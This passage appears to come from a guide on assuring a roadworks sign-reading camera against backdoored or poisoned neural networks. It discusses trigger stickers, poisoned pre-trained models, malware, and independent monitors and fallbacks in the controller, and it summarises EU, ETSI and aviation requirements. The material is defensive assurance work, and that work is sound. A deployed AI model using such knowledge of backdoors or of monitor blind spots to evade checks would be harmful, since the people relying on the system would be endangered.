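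If the assessor doesn't know how the checks are related, they can claim only that the three together miss no more than 10%, the same as one check alone. Reese and colleagues advise buyers to layer their defences, but a new layer helps only if it can catch something the others miss.

Multiplying is also risky when several claims must all be true. If the assessor is 95% sure of each of the first five claims about the camera, multiplying gives 0.95^5, or 77%. Adding up the doubts is safer. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so the assessor can be at least 75% sure that all five claims are true, however they are related. The 95% is still a judgement, though, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look rigorous.

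To find hidden connections between the checks, the assessor can assume that one party is dishonest or one component is infected, and cross out all the evidence that depends on it. If the device maker is dishonest, the assessor can't rely on the attestation report, the list of approved hashes or the record of the conversion, but can still use evidence such as the comparison of the firmware with open-source code, the traffic recorded by somebody else's router, and the camera's outputs when shown printed signs. If the main processor is infected, the assessor can't rely on the memory hash or the known-answer test, because the same malware can fake both.

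Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be sufficiently independent of development, which for a critical system may mean using a separate team or organisation. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) also recommends independent security testers. But a separate team is not very independent if it uses the developer's compiler and test images.

### Where to spend a limited budget

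For the camera at the roadworks, a sensible order is:

1. Decide what harm a wrong answer could do, and limit what the camera's output can control.
2. List the components, refuse model formats that can run code, and record the hashes and signatures.
3. Read the firmware of a spare camera, test secure boot and start recording network traffic.
4. Repeat the conversion with independent tools.
5. Test the finished camera on 10,000 pictures and compare its scores with those of a second chip.
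6. Scan the weights, search for triggers and try the suspicious patterns on the camera.
7. Prove that small stickers can't change the label of a few important pictures.
8. Pay a laboratory to inspect the chip.

Most of the early steps take little effort, and the later ones depend on them. A scan of the reference model is of little use if the camera may be running a different network. The traffic recording takes weeks but needs little attention, so it can continue during the other work.

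The order of the steps depends on the attacker's access. If strangers can run programs on the same accelerator, memory protection should come near the top. If a camera runs only its maker's software, Rowhammer can be addressed late. If passers-by can reach the camera, seals and disabled debugging ports should come before any mathematical analysis. A company that distrusts its model supplier should consider training its own network before paying for step 6. Chip inspection is worth doing earlier only if the attacker might have influenced the chip's design or manufacture and many cameras use the chip.

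The harm matters just as much, so if the camera only counted signs for a maintenance survey, the authority could reasonably stop after step 5. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, also wants the effort to match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system. It adds that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

If a wrong broadcast could kill someone, completing all eight steps still does not settle the sixth claim. Beyond a certain point, the authority will probably gain more by limiting the harm a bad network could do than by scanning it again.

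### Designing for a network that may be bad

The authority assumes that the network may give the worst possible answer at the worst time, and therefore limits the damage it can do, so that safety doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. AMLAS allows engineers to set less demanding requirements for a network if components that don't use machine learning provide a backup.

The controller could act as an independent monitor by storing the day's plan of signs. If the plan contains only "stop" and "30 km/h", the controller rejects a report of "80 km/h", regardless of the camera's scores. The check is a short program that a person can read. It won't catch a stop sign reported as 30 km/h, because both signs are in the plan.

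The authority can also limit what the camera's output can trigger. The controller might broadcast "stop" as soon as the camera reports it, and continue until a worker presses a switch to confirm that the sign has gone. A yellow sticker then couldn't cancel a stop sign that the camera had already read. A sticker that was on the sign from the beginning would still work, because the camera would never report "stop". An attacker could also cause false stops and long queues, although that is usually less dangerous than a missed stop.

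Limiting the camera's connections helps against malware. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. If a separate router let the camera contact only the controller, malware like Keenadu couldn't download its harmful modules directly from the attackers' server.

A second camera with a network from another supplier may not respond to the same sticker. Better still, the authority could put a radio tag in each sign, so the controller can read the sign without a picture. When the tag and the camera give different readings, the controller switches to a safe fallback.

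Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. At the roadworks, the fallback could be a broadcast telling drivers to slow down and obey the signs they see. The broadcast should also start if the controller receives no valid report for two seconds, since malware could switch the camera off. Handing over to a person works only if that person is ready, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

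The main weakness of these designs is common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack defeats several safeguards at once. Two suppliers may have adapted the same public model, or trained on the same poisoned pictures, so both networks respond to the yellow square. Both cameras may contain the same image sensor with the same faulty firmware. If the cameras and the controller all accept updates signed with one key, someone who steals that key can alter all of them.

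The radio tag solves the sticker problem but not the stolen key problem. Every broadcast also passes through the controller, so the assessor has to check the controller's firmware as carefully as the camera's. Crossing out whatever depends on one dishonest party works for these safeguards too.

### What the law and the standards require

The main laws and standards mostly require measures that suit the risk, along with tests and records. None of them requires proof that a network has no hidden behaviour.

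*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. The article also accepts backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to bring the legal terms closer to those of machine learning research.

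As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in road traffic management. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, listed in Annex I. The Omnibus itself came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

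Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The roadworks camera probably qualifies, but a camera that counts signs for a survey probably doesn't. If the maker sells the first camera of a model before the deadline, later cameras of the same design are also exempt until the design changes significantly. But a system intended for public authorities, such as this one, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

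The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements in general. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties start on 11 December 2027, including protecting the integrity of programs and settings. They will also have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but this duty doesn't cover a backdoor that nobody has found. According to the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the maker's declaration of conformity covers them.

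ETSI adopted its baseline standard for AI, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, and anyone planning to use a released model to repeat its evaluations. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will still carry a higher risk after all these controls, and that developers may never discover poisoned data. Its separate standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, recommends secure boot but has no special rules for neural networks.

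Aviation has detailed guidance but no finished rules. EASA's guidance on machine learning calls for evidence that a system does its intended job safely within stated limits. EASA published the second issue in March 2024 and proposed a third on 3 June 2026, accepting comments until 12 August. In November 2025 it also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to each area of aviation.

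ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, so it would apply to the network in a car but not to the same network in a camera on a pole. It deals more with faults and inadequate performance than with sabotage. The taxonomy of attacks that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST is meant to provide a common language for future standards and guides, and it imposes no requirements.

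A buyer who wants stronger evidence therefore has to ask for it in the contract. For the camera, the authority could require the weights in a safe format, the training pictures, the full conversion record and a few spare cameras that its assessor may take apart.
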